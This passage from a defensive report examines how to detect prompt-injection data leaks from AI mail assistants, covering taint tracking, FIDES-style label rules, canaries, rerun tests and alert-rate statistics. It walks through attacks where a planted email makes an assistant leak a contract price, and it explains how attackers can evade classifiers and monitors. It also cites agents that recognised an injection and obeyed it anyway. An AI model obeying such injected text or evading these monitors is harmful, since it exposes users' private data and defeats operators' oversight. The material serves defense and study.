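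Wang and colleagues also found few reports of traces protected against tampering. This matters on a machine where an agent can run commands, because the agent could follow an injected instruction to delete or alter the log. The monitoring software should send each record to another machine as soon as it is written.

### The user's browser is on another machine

Both systems monitor the agent's own machine, so they can't record a remote user's browser displaying an answer. For the mail assistant, AgentLoupe on the server could record the model's answer, including the image address containing the contract price, and the connection that delivered the answer to the employee. But the browser on the employee's laptop would then request the image, and the server's kernel would have no record of that request. The label wouldn't reach the laptop either, because it is stored in the server's memory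 and isn't part of the answer.

These systems could therefore supply the answer in an attack like EchoLeak, but not the image request that leaked the data. They could supply both in an attack like Silent Egress, where the agent's own tool sends the request.

An operator whose assistant displays images and also runs commands needs both proxy tokens and machine records, and can match them by trace ID. AgentLoupe captures requests to the model before encryption, so if the assistant adds a `traceparent` header to those requests, the captured text should contain the trace ID next to AgentLoupe's own label. The operator can use the proxy's answer ID to find the same trace, and then use the trace to find the emails that were in the context.

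## Testing what a request carries and what caused it

The chain of records shows which documents could have affected a request, but not which ones did. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between what happened in an agent's run and what influenced the outcome.

The remaining questions are whether the request depends on private data (condition 3) and whether the assistant would have sent the same request without the outside content (condition 4). They need separate tests because they usually concern different documents. In the running example, the price came from the colleague's note, but the stranger's email caused the request.

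### Searching a request for private data

Suppose the colleague's note reads "We will accept 48,250 euros for the Harbor contract", followed by a random reference code that appears nowhere else. A monitor can check a request for this note in four ways.

Exact matching searches the request for known private values. The software first has to put both texts in the same form, for example by removing commas, or it would miss a price of "48,250" written as "48250". Short values also match by accident. A random 20-digit tracking number has about a 16 in 100,000 chance of containing a given five-digit sequence. That is negligible for one price, but if the context holds 200 different five-digit numbers, about 3% of such tracking numbers will match one of them.

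Matching after decoding finds parts of the address that could be encoded text, decodes them and searches the result. The price is `NDgyNTA=` in base64 and `3438323530` in hexadecimal. Searching only for those two strings can miss the price, because base64 encodes the same digits differently depending on their position in a longer text. The software should repeat the decoding a few times in case the text was encoded more than once. It will still miss any encoding its developers didn't think of, including one the attacker invented.

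Fingerprints are for longer passages. The software splits the private text into overlapping sequences of, say, four words, and computes a hash of each. The nine-word sentence above has six sequences. If a request contains everything from "accept" onward, four of the six match. The monitor can store the hashes, preferably made with a secret key, instead of the text. However, rewording the sentence prevents a match.

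The reference code is a canary. If it appears in a request, text from the note was almost certainly copied. The code has to be ordinary text because marks in a document's formatting usually disappear when software extracts the plain text, as *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) explains. Canary files that contact a server when opened also tend to fail, because AI services typically remove active content.

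| What the request contains | Exact match | Match after decoding | Fingerprint | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole note | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| The price alone | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| The price in base64 | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| "Just under fifty thousand" | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| One of two public addresses, chosen by whether the price is above 40,000 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

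Rewording is a serious problem in practice. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) tested a filter for systems in which agents pass messages to one another, often restating a value in their own words. The filter cut the rate of unauthorized disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25%, and 95.5% of the remaining disclosures happened because the detector missed the value. Redacting everything the detector found, regardless of recipient, still left a rate of 28.3%. It also removed about four-fifths of the permitted disclosures, so a match should count as suspicious only if the recipient has no right to the data.

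Canaries can also be decoys, such as fake passwords that nobody has a reason to use. *PHANTOM* (2026) mentions an online service, Canarytokens, that supplies them ready-made. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for their value. If the context holds *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and an attacker takes one at random, the chance of detection is

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β),

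where β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked decoy. With one real key, four decoys and a β of 5%, that is 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. The formula fails if anything in the context shows which key is real. Decoys are also a poor fit for the Harbor note, because the assistant might put a fake price in the employee's summary.

The wording of condition 3 suggests a more general test, in which an investigator changes the price in the note to 51,900, runs the model again, and checks whether the requested address changes. This works for any encoding, but with the choice between two addresses, the request would change only if the new price fell on the other side of the attacker's threshold, so the investigator should try several values.

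### A request with none of the attacker's words

Now suppose the stranger's email tells the assistant to post today's summary on the company's public status page, and the assistant has a tool for posting there. The tool call contains the contract price and the company's own address. The call contains no phrase from the email, so comparing the two texts finds no match, even though the assistant would not have posted the summary without the email.

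Many leaks leave one textual clue, the destination. If an unfamiliar host name appears in an image address and in the stranger's email but nowhere else in the context, the email probably caused the request. This check takes almost no compute and is worth running first. It misses the status-page attack because the tool already has a fixed destination.

### How NeuroTaint traces a source

NeuroTaint, a research system from April 2026, looks for both copied text and influence. It uses taint tracking, which means labeling content from chosen sources and following the labels to see whether they reach a sink, an action that can cause harm. The operator lists the sources, such as a tool that reads email, and the sinks, such as a tool that sends it. After the agent has finished, NeuroTaint audits each sink as follows:

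1. **Provenance graph.** It records every tool call and labels content from the sources. It saves the labels along with anything the agent stores in memory, so they survive into later sessions. The graph gives no verdict. It only supplies the sources that could have reached the sink.
2. **Canary.** It adds a unique code to the text that each source returns, then looks for the code in the sink's arguments.
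3. **String overlap.** It measures how much text the source and the argument share, and reports a match if this is at least 15% of the shorter one.
4. **Embedding similarity.** It converts both texts into embeddings and reports a match if their similarity is at least 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
5. **Comparison by chunks.** It splits the source into groups of sentences and compares each group separately, because one injected sentence barely affects the embedding of a long page.
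6. **Removal.** If steps 2 to 5 find nothing, it replaces the source's text with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and tests whether the agent would still have taken the action.

A leak monitor would have to run this twice with different sources. Steps 2 to 5 address condition 3 when the sources are private documents, and step 6 addresses condition 4 when the sources are outside content. If the operator lists only outside content as sources, NeuroTaint could trace the status-page post to the stranger's email without detecting that the post contained the price.

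The canary step is weaker here than in a private file. A code added at the end of a document would be among the first things lost when a summary cuts off the end, although NeuroTaint argues that it would survive. An operator also can't add a code to a web page that the agent loads in an ordinary browser, outside the monitored tools.

### Why the kind of string overlap matters

Step 3 could refer to either a common substring or a common subsequence. A common substring is an unbroken run of characters that appears in both texts. A common subsequence is a series of characters that appears in both in the same order, possibly with other characters in between. NeuroTaint's published formula uses the subsequence, although its developers explain one example in terms of contiguous overlap.

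A subsequence is close to useless for this purpose. Treat ordinary text as random characters, in which character *i* has frequency *pᵢ*. The average wait for that character is 1/*pᵢ*. For a phrase with the same frequencies, the average wait per character is therefore

Σ *pᵢ* × (1/*pᵢ*) = 27,

since there are 26 letters and a space. A 30-character phrase takes about 30 × 27 = 810 characters to appear as a subsequence, so it will often turn up in an unrelated email of 150 words. NeuroTaint's threshold requires only 15% of the phrase, which is five characters. Nearly any two English sentences have five characters in the same order.

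The published results don't fit that rule. In its main test, NeuroTaint flagged only 1 of 140 scenarios that contained both a source and a sink but no connection between them. A subsequence rule should have flagged most of these scenarios if they contained ordinary text, so the code probably applies a stricter rule than the formula.

A substring rule is much better, but it can also produce false matches on short arguments. Five consecutive characters are still enough to match a 30-character argument, and the word "the" with a space on each side is five characters. A fixed minimum of perhaps 20 consecutive characters would avoid this, but the monitor would then need exact matching for short secrets such as the price.

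### Predicting the agent's behavior or rerunning it

To test for influence, NeuroTaint gives a judge model the original history and an edited one, and prompts it to say whether the agent would still make the same call. The judge answers yes or no and states its confidence. NeuroTaint does not rerun the agent, although its definition of influence refers to a second run in which the source is neutral, and one of its examples describes querying the agent again.

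A prediction takes little compute, but it depends on what the judge rates as plausible. He and colleagues warn that attackers can easily manipulate attribution based on plausibility. An email might present the status-page post as part of the employee's normal morning routine, and the judge could then predict that the assistant would have posted anyway.

A real rerun takes more work:

1. Restore the recorded context, model version and settings.
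2. Replace all the outside content with neutral placeholders.
3. Run the model with its tools disconnected, supplying recorded results where it needs them, and stop when it proposes a request. Otherwise the rerun could leak the data a second time.
4. Compare the proposed request with the one that was sent.
5. Repeat with both the original and the edited context, since the model's answers vary.

The number of repeats needed depends on how reliably the injection works. Suppose the original context produces the request every time and the edited one never does. With three runs of each, Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of 2/20 = 0.10, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Four runs of each give 2/70, or about 0.03. An injection that works only half the time requires more runs. Five successes in ten runs against none in ten also gives about 0.03.

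Step 2 replaces everything at once because replacing one source at a time, as NeuroTaint does, can miss a cause. If the stranger sends the same email twice, removing either copy leaves the other in place, so each test shows that the agent would have acted anyway. After removing everything, the investigator can put the items back one at a time. Any item that brings the request back by itself was enough to cause it.

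*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses another shortcut. Only when the model proposes a sensitive action, the defense removes one part of the context at a time and measures how much each part supported that action. If outside text supported it more than the user's request did, the defense cleans that text. This is fast enough to use before the action takes place, but sending the same email twice should weaken this defense too.

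### What the TaintBench scores show

To test NeuroTaint, its developers built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, content from a source reaches or influences a sink. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses labels to decide which tool calls to allow. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
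|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

The breakdown by type of scenario is more informative:

| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected: canary copied | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Connected: text copied | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Connected: meaning kept, wording changed | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Connected: evidence in separate chunks | 15 | 15 | 6 |
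| Connected: influence without copied content | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Not connected: source and sink both present | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Not connected: clean run | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Not connected: same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Not connected: model already knew the content | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint flagged all 14 scenarios in which the sink's content was on the same topic as the source but didn't come from it. This suggests it would raise many false alarms on an email assistant, whose requests are often on the same topic as the emails it has just read. The overall precision looks good because only 20 of the 200 unconnected scenarios were hard in this way, and because half of all the scenarios were connected, a much larger share than in ordinary traffic.

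The developers cite the results for the connected scenarios as an ablation, a test of what each component contributes. But they grouped the scenarios by the evidence each was designed to require, and the table doesn't include a run with a component switched off. The influence row still suggests that the removal step is useful, because those scenarios were designed to have no copied content for the other steps to find. The groups also correspond closely to NeuroTaint's own steps, so the benchmark favors a detector built like NeuroTaint.

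NeuroTaint's developers list a stricter embedding threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If these are the settings for the harmless scenarios, NeuroTaint needed stronger evidence to raise an alert in exactly the cases where an alert would count as an error. An operator can't set thresholds this way, because nobody knows in advance which runs are harmless.

The comparison with FIDES is weak. FIDES did worse than a detector that flagged every scenario, which would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. On four of the frameworks it flagged nothing in 80 scenarios, which looks more like a connection problem than repeated misclassification. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, other teams' benchmarks with labeled unsafe actions, the two systems had nearly identical F1 scores.

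Most of these results come from agents running on GPT-4.1 mini. When the developers switched the agent to Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. They suggest that the stronger model often stopped before reaching the sink. TaintBench still counts such a run as a missed connection because its labels are based on what should happen in a scenario, so the lower recall doesn't show that NeuroTaint became worse at detection.

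A second model can remove many of the false alarms. In the best result, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed NeuroTaint's 203 alerts, dismissed all 16 false ones and kept 179 of the 187 correct ones. However, Claude had been told that test markers stood for sensitive data and that any marker reaching a sink was unsafe, and real private data has no such markers.

The audit added an average of 0.25 seconds per run, and the judge's queries averaged 457 tokens where the developers had token counts. Auditing a mail assistant would probably use more tokens, because each query has to include the agent's history and a morning's unread email could easily contain thousands of tokens.

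### How FIDES decides before a tool runs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which gives every item two labels rather than trying to establish where the text in a request came from. The integrity label records whether the item comes from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read text based on both.

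Nobody can tell reliably which parts of its context a model used, so its output gets the combined labels of everything in the context. FIDES then checks two rules before a tool runs:

1. A consequential action can go ahead only if its labels are trusted.
2. Data can go only to people who may read everything it was based on.

In the status-page example, the stranger's email makes the context untrusted, so the first rule blocks the post. The second rule blocks it too, because the public isn't allowed to read the colleague's note. FIDES would block the post even if it contained no copied text. A system designed this way should also have blocked many of TaintBench's influence scenarios, which is another reason to doubt that the benchmark tested FIDES as its designers intended.

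This strictness would make an ordinary assistant almost useless, since reading one outside email would block most later actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. If the task requires reading the text, a separate model without tools reads it and returns a result, which can be limited to yes or no. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) credits this arrangement, the Dual LLM pattern, to Willison. The main model can have three emails summarized and sent to a colleague without reading them.

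Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With the rules in place, no attack succeeded against either agent, whereas 152 had succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. But the researchers had labeled as untrusted every data field that any AgentDojo attack used. A real operator has no such list and may trust a field that an attacker can write to.

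FIDES can stop the status-page post, whereas NeuroTaint can only report it afterward. FIDES also doesn't rely on a similarity threshold or a judge's opinion to make its decision. But it refuses many harmless actions and doesn't identify which email caused a problem. Microsoft (2026) has included FIDES as an experimental feature in its Agent Framework since May.

Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, so an image in an answer would get through unless the operator also treats displaying the answer as a sink. FIDES also doesn't prevent someone from learning a little from which tools the agent calls or from the timing or size of its messages. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking such signals would rule out nearly every public action after the agent has read private data.

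### When outside content has a legitimate influence

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the contract price to the address in a supplier's latest email. The context contains both outside content and private data. The outgoing request contains the price, and without the supplier's email the assistant would have had no address to send it to. All four conditions for a leak hold, even though the assistant did what the employee asked.

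Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested how often detectors confuse these situations. In their example, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number. The tool's result has to influence the transfer, but the user chose the recipient. They built 24 such cases and, in each, moved one necessary value from the user's request to a legitimate tool's result without changing the action.

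This harmless change made a score modeled on CausalArmor's more attack-like in all 24 cases, with each of two scoring models. On average, it moved the score further than changing the action to an unauthorized one did. The score contained some information about attacks, but at a threshold with no false alarms, it caught only 12 of 48 unauthorized actions with one model and 18 of 48 with the other.

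AttriGuard, a defense by He and colleagues, also had trouble with these cases. It compares each proposed tool call with those from a second run in which outside text has less influence, and automatically allows exact matches. It blocked 113 of 240 authorized calls and 87 of 240 unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the unauthorized calls matched the second run and so skipped the stricter check. AttriGuard did better in a live test, where outside text conflicted with the user's request, and unauthorized outcomes fell from 17 of 70 runs to 2 of 70.

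Removal tests therefore identify what influenced a request, but a monitor needs another way to decide whether the user permitted that influence. For the supplier's address, the monitor could check that the email came from a verified supplier account and that the employee had asked to send the price to that address. If the stranger only pretended to be the supplier, the first check should fail. The status-page post fails the second check because the employee asked only for a summary.

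### Signals inside the model

An operator that runs its own model can also examine the model's internal activity, which may reveal an attack before any text leaves. But it is hard to tell what a signal detects. Gupta and Tembey compared five detectors on attacks that worked and attacks that failed. The scores below are for Gemma, and a score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed |
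|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Signs that the model has just met an injection | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | Outside text that registers as a system instruction | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | Presence of an injection | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | Concepts related to attacks | 0.519 | 0.788 |

The direction was the same for all five on Qwen, possibly because an obvious injection is easy both to recognize and to refuse. Gupta and Tembey also describe a test called BASIS, in which a detector trained to find injections found them perfectly but scored only 0.707 at picking out the ones that worked. A detector trained on successful attacks scored 0.953.

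Recognizing an injection doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it either. In another experiment they cite, a probe flagged 634 steps in which an agent had encountered an injection. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but took no defensive action. An alarm for recognized injections would therefore go off both for attacks the model refused and for attacks it obeyed.

Chauhan and Revankar looked for leaks instead of injections, using a probe for signs that a model is about to use a secret from its context. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 0.998, compared with 0.73 for a substring search of the output and 0.90 for embeddings. It also worked on encodings absent from its training data. But they knew where the credentials were in the context, and they didn't test credentials passed in tool calls, the route used in Silent Egress.

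*MIRAGE* (2026) reports a probe for hidden encoding, which would address the main weakness of text matching. After training on eight families of encoding, the probe recognized a ninth with scores of 0.975 or higher. However, its false-alarm rate on harmless encoding ranged from 0% on one model to 100% on another, so an operator would have to measure that rate again for every new model. A company that uses a hosted assistant can't run these probes, because they require access to the model's internal activity.

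## Setting alert rules when attacks are rare

Real attacks are far rarer in a company's traffic than in TaintBench. Almost every answer in that traffic is harmless, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. The choice of alert rule depends at least as much on how rare attacks are as on how good the tests are.

### Ten attacks in a million answers

In an example with invented numbers, an assistant gives 1,000,000 answers a day, and 10 of them leak data to an attacker. A classifier at the ingestion layer has a recall of 80%, so it flags 8 of the 10 attacks. Its false-positive rate is 1%, so it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless answers. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is 0.08%. An analyst would have to check about 1,250 alerts to find one attack.

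When a detector is right on 99% of harmless answers, people tend to overestimate how many of its alarms are real because they overlook how rare attacks are. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. His imaginary site produced 1,000,000 log records a day and had two intrusions, each of which left ten records. Even a detector that caught all the intrusion records would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of them at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real, so false alarms limit such a system much more than missed attacks do.

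Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a person would put up with. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most operators no longer trust an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

An operator can work backward from a target. If π is the share of answers that are attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

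precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

With an attack rate π of 1 in 100,000 and a recall of 70%, half of the alerts will be real only if the false-positive rate *f* is about 7 in a million. The size of the company doesn't change this. A company with 40,000 answers a day would get 25 times fewer false alarms than one with a million, but at the same attack rate it would also have 25 times fewer attacks to find.

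These rates have to be per answer, because one answer can draw on many documents. If a classifier flags 1% of harmless emails and a summary covers 20 of them, about 18% of harmless summaries (1 − 0.99²⁰) will include a flagged email. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this effect on AgentDojo's harmless tasks. One detector flagged 3.5% of tool outputs, but 12.4% of tasks had at least one flagged output.

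### Published scores at realistic attack rates

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) reports that NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms in TaintBench's 200 unconnected scenarios, a false-positive rate of 8%. If only one run in 1,000 had a real connection, 100,000 runs would produce about 94 correct alerts and 8,000 false ones, and precision would fall from 92% on TaintBench to about 1%.

NeuroTaint's 8% false-positive rate also depends on the mix of harmless traffic. Fifteen of the 16 false alarms came from the 20 hardest unconnected scenarios, most of which only shared a topic with the source. If such cases made up 1% of harmless traffic instead of 10%, the false-positive rate would be about 1.3% and the precision about 7%. They probably make up more than 1% of an email assistant's harmless traffic.

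No false alarms remained after Claude reviewed these alerts, but seeing none in 200 harmless scenarios is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.5%. At that rate, if one case in 1,000 were a real attack, fewer than 6% of the remaining alerts would be correct.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) made a similar conversion for prompt-injection classifiers. Its best classifier had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data, but its precision fell from 0.893 when one input in ten was an attack to 0.070 when one in a thousand was. At the invented rate of 10 attacks per million, about one alert in 1,330 would be real.

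This classifier also ranked attacks above harmless inputs almost perfectly. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns against relying on such rankings. It treats ranking and the decision to block as separate problems, because a detector with good overall scores may still block too many legitimate prompts. *PromptShield* (2025) concludes that a low false-positive rate matters more than catching every attack.

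Published false-positive rates vary too much to guide the choice of alert rules. Liu ran 15 detectors on harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks and found false-positive rates from 0% to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message whose full text was "Password updated."

Liu then set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless outputs. The best detector caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo, about the same as the invented classifier, which catches 80% at the same false-positive rate. PIGuard caught 2% of the AgentDojo injections. It caught 95% on another benchmark, BIPIA, but its training data included more than 1,000 examples from BIPIA.

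The detectors' ranking by false-positive rate was similar on both agent benchmarks, but their ranking by recall was not. This is convenient for operators, who have plenty of harmless traffic for measuring false alarms but few real attacks for measuring recall.

### Combining the flags from three layers

We can extend the invented example with two more checks. The generation-layer check has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and the rendering-layer check has 95% recall and a 3% false-positive rate. For now, we assume the three checks make errors independently, so a mistaken flag from one doesn't make a mistaken flag from another more likely.

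| Rule for raising an alert | Attacks caught, of 10 | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion flag alone | 8.0 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| Any one flag | 9.99 | 58,900 | 0.02% |
| At least two flags | 9.7 | 1,090 | 0.9% |
| All three flags | 6.8 | 6 | 53% |

The "any" rule catches nearly everything but produces the false alarms of all three checks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes this tradeoff in prompt-shield, an open-source tool that combines several detectors. Adding one detector raised the tool's F1 on a public benchmark from 0.033 to 0.378, but also raised its false-alarm rate on harmless look-alikes from 0.9% to 3.8%.

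If false positives are independent, the "all" rule has a false-positive rate of 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.03, or 6 in a million. This low rate is the main statistical argument for joining the layers, but the independence assumption is unlikely to hold.

Suppose the generation and rendering checks are each as accurate as before, but the rendering check now flags half of the harmless answers that the generation check flags, instead of 3%. The share of harmless answers with all three flags is then 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 100 in a million. The "all" rule now raises about 100 false alarms a day, and its precision drops from 53% to 6%. The "at least two" rule raises about 10,300 false alarms a day instead of 1,090.

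### Harmless requests that set off several flags

This overlap is likely because the generation and rendering checks often examine the same address, first in the answer and then in the request, so anything odd about it can trigger both. Here are four ordinary examples.

| Harmless answer | What triggers the flags | Fact that distinguishes it from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter summary with a tracking image | An outside host and a long code that is different for each recipient | The newsletter contains exactly the same address |
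| Directions with a map image | The employee's home address in the parameters | The application's map feature built the address from the employee's own request |
| Link to download a report | A long, random-looking signature | The company's own storage service issued the link |
| Link that the employee asked to share | A private file going to another person | The employee named the file and the recipient |

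An operator can use the facts in the last column to suppress alerts, but should avoid exempting a whole host. If every request to the map service is exempt, an attacker who finds a way to read or forward data from that service has an unmonitored route. The Teams host provided such a route in EchoLeak.

Another remedy is to train the classifiers on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that its detector, trained on two collections of attacks, flagged 65.2% of the harmless prompts in NotInject, a test set full of words common in injections. The paper recommends adding such prompts to the training data.

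Training on harmless look-alikes may not help much with prompts unlike the added examples. After Shire and Kim added 419 look-alikes to their training data, the best classifier's false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on prompts written in a similar style, but stayed at 31% on security-related prompts from public collections. A sensible next step would be to train on look-alikes from the operator's own traffic, although Shire and Kim didn't test whether this closes the gap.

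### Facts and verdicts

The "all" rule has another weakness that tuning can't fix. The ingestion classifier checks text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker can word the email to get past it, as happened in EchoLeak. The "all" rule then can't raise an alert, however suspicious the later request looks. Its recall for such an attack is zero, even though each of the other two checks would have caught it at least 90% of the time.

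In one of Munirathinam's tests, a detector that compares text with known attacks caught 19 of 20 attacks. It caught none after an attacker who knew its scoring table reworded them. In another test, attacks tailored to a detector of writing style always got past it, but prompt-shield's full set of detectors still caught all 20. This result favors alert rules that don't require every detector to agree. However, the attacks targeted only one detector, and an attacker who targeted the whole set would probably do better.

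An indirect injection can't work unless outside content is in the context, and the retrieval log records whether it was. Unlike the ingestion classifier's verdict, this record doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, so an operator could replace the verdict with it and keep the other two flags.

Suppose that outside content is present in all 10 attacks and in 60% of harmless answers. Given the overlap between the generation and rendering checks, the new rule catches 8.6 attacks instead of 6.8, including those that evade the classifier. But it also raises about 6,000 false alarms a day, because outside content is common in harmless answers too.

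Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, measured the same problem in real agents. The attacker plants an instruction in an agent's long-term memory, and the agent later retrieves it and sends out data. A monitor can check whether the agent read its memory before sending something. The agent had done so in all 289 successful attacks in which it could get the planted text only through a logged tool call.

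It was also true of much harmless work, since agents often look up a contact or a preference before they write to someone. Across 13 models, the false-positive rate was between 24.7% and 57.6%. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of alerts would be real. At 10 attacks per million sessions, even the lowest rate would produce nearly 25,000 false alarms for each attack.

Even with an added check on the recipient, the rule raised too many false alarms. The recipient check alone flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and the two checks together still flagged 45%. Leong had recommended the memory pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew the recommendation after these results.

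Facts also depend on complete logs. When the software put remembered text straight into the context without a tool call, attacks still succeeded but the pattern disappeared from the log. The solution there is to record what the software adds to the context as well as what the agent requests.

The most useful facts are therefore ones that an attack can hardly avoid and that ordinary traffic rarely contains. For example, a monitor could look for a value from a confidential document in an address whose host appears only in the outside content. Suppose 70% of attacks and 1 in 10,000 harmless answers match this rule. By itself, it would catch 7 attacks a day with 100 false alarms, about the same as the "all" rule with overlap. An attacker couldn't evade it by rewording the email, but could by encoding the value in a way the monitor can't decode, which is why the rule misses the other 30%.

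More common facts can still be used to choose which answers get a slower test. The rule with 6,000 false alarms a day flags far too many answers for a person to review, but those answers could go to the test that reruns the model without the outside content. Running the original context and the edited one four times each would add 48,000 runs a day, or about 5% more work for the model. If the reruns confirmed 95% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless answers, an analyst would receive about 8 real alerts and 60 false ones a day. Some of the false alerts would occur because the user had authorized the outside influence, as in the supplier example.

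### A weighted score

Rules that count flags treat all flags alike. A weighted score instead gives each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often it occurs in attacks as in harmless answers. For a flag, this is the recall divided by the false-positive rate. A missing flag is also evidence, and its ratio is the share of attacks without the flag divided by the share of harmless answers without it.

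| Check | Ratio if it raises a flag | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | 80 | 0.20 |
| Generation | 45 | 0.10 |
| Rendering | 32 | 0.05 |

The monitor starts with the odds of an attack before it has any evidence, here 1 to 99,999, and multiplies by the ratio for each check:

odds of an attack = starting odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃.

With all three flags, the odds are about 1.14 to 1, a probability of 53%, which matches the earlier table. Many systems add the logarithms of the ratios instead, which gives the same ranking. The operator can then send analysts as many of the highest-scoring answers each day as they have time to check.

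The score handles an evaded classifier better than the "all" rule does, because a missing flag lowers the odds without ruling out an alert. Still, if only the generation and rendering checks raise flags, the probability is only 0.3%, partly because the missing ingestion flag divides the odds by five, even though the attacker may have chosen the wording to avoid that flag. Setting this ratio to 1, so that a pass from the classifier leaves the odds unchanged, raises the probability to 1.4%. This is probably the safer setting for checks that an attacker can practice against.

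Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the checks are independent, both among attacks and among harmless answers. With the overlap described earlier, half of the harmless answers that have a generation flag also have a rendering flag. Once an answer has a generation flag, a rendering flag therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, not 32. A score that ignores this overlap will assign a 53% probability of attack to answers of which only 6% are attacks.

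An operator can correct the error by treating the generation and rendering checks as one piece of evidence with four possible outcomes. In the example, both flags occur together in 85.5% of attacks and 1% of harmless answers, so the pair is 85.5 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless answer. The harmless share is easy to measure with a million answers a day, but the attack share has to come mostly from simulated attacks, which may not resemble real ones. The score is therefore more trustworthy for ranking answers than as an exact probability.

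The same score can include rare facts. A confidential value going to a host that appears only in the outside content would have a ratio of 0.7/0.0001, or 7,000, far higher than any classifier's ratio. But this fact would often occur with the generation flag, so the two also need a joint ratio.

### How common injections are on the web

All these results depend on the starting odds, which come from an invented rate of 10 attacks per million answers. The nearest large measurement covers web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 crawl of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and reviewed the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million addresses.

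That number looks close to the invented rate, but it counts pages that contain any kind of injection, not attacks that succeed. After adding two other data sources, Khodayari and colleagues had 15,387 confirmed injections. Only 13 were meant to extract data, of which nine were requests for the operator's instructions and four were requests for secrets. Many of the rest were meant to spoil the output of web scrapers, promote a product or stop AI systems from reusing a page. The sites' own operators wrote more than three-quarters of the injections.

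The injections rarely worked in tests. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the pages in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate ranged from 0.2% for raw server responses to 8% for small models reading plain text, where nothing showed that the instruction had been hidden on the page. Some of the low rates overstate the models' resistance, because long pages often caused errors before a model could produce a summary.

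A rough calculation shows that an assistant could read injections every day and still rarely lose data to one. If each of the million daily answers draws on ten random web pages, the assistant would read about 80 injections a day. If 13 in 15,387 of those seek data and 1.6% of the data-seeking ones succeed, an attack would succeed about once every two and a half years.

The web figures describe background noise better than targeted attacks, so they offer little reassurance. An attacker who wants a company's data can email a chosen employee instead of waiting for the company's assistant to find a random page, and the crawl contains no mailboxes. The count is also a lower bound, since the search could miss injections that used new wording, other languages or images, or that a site showed only to AI agents.

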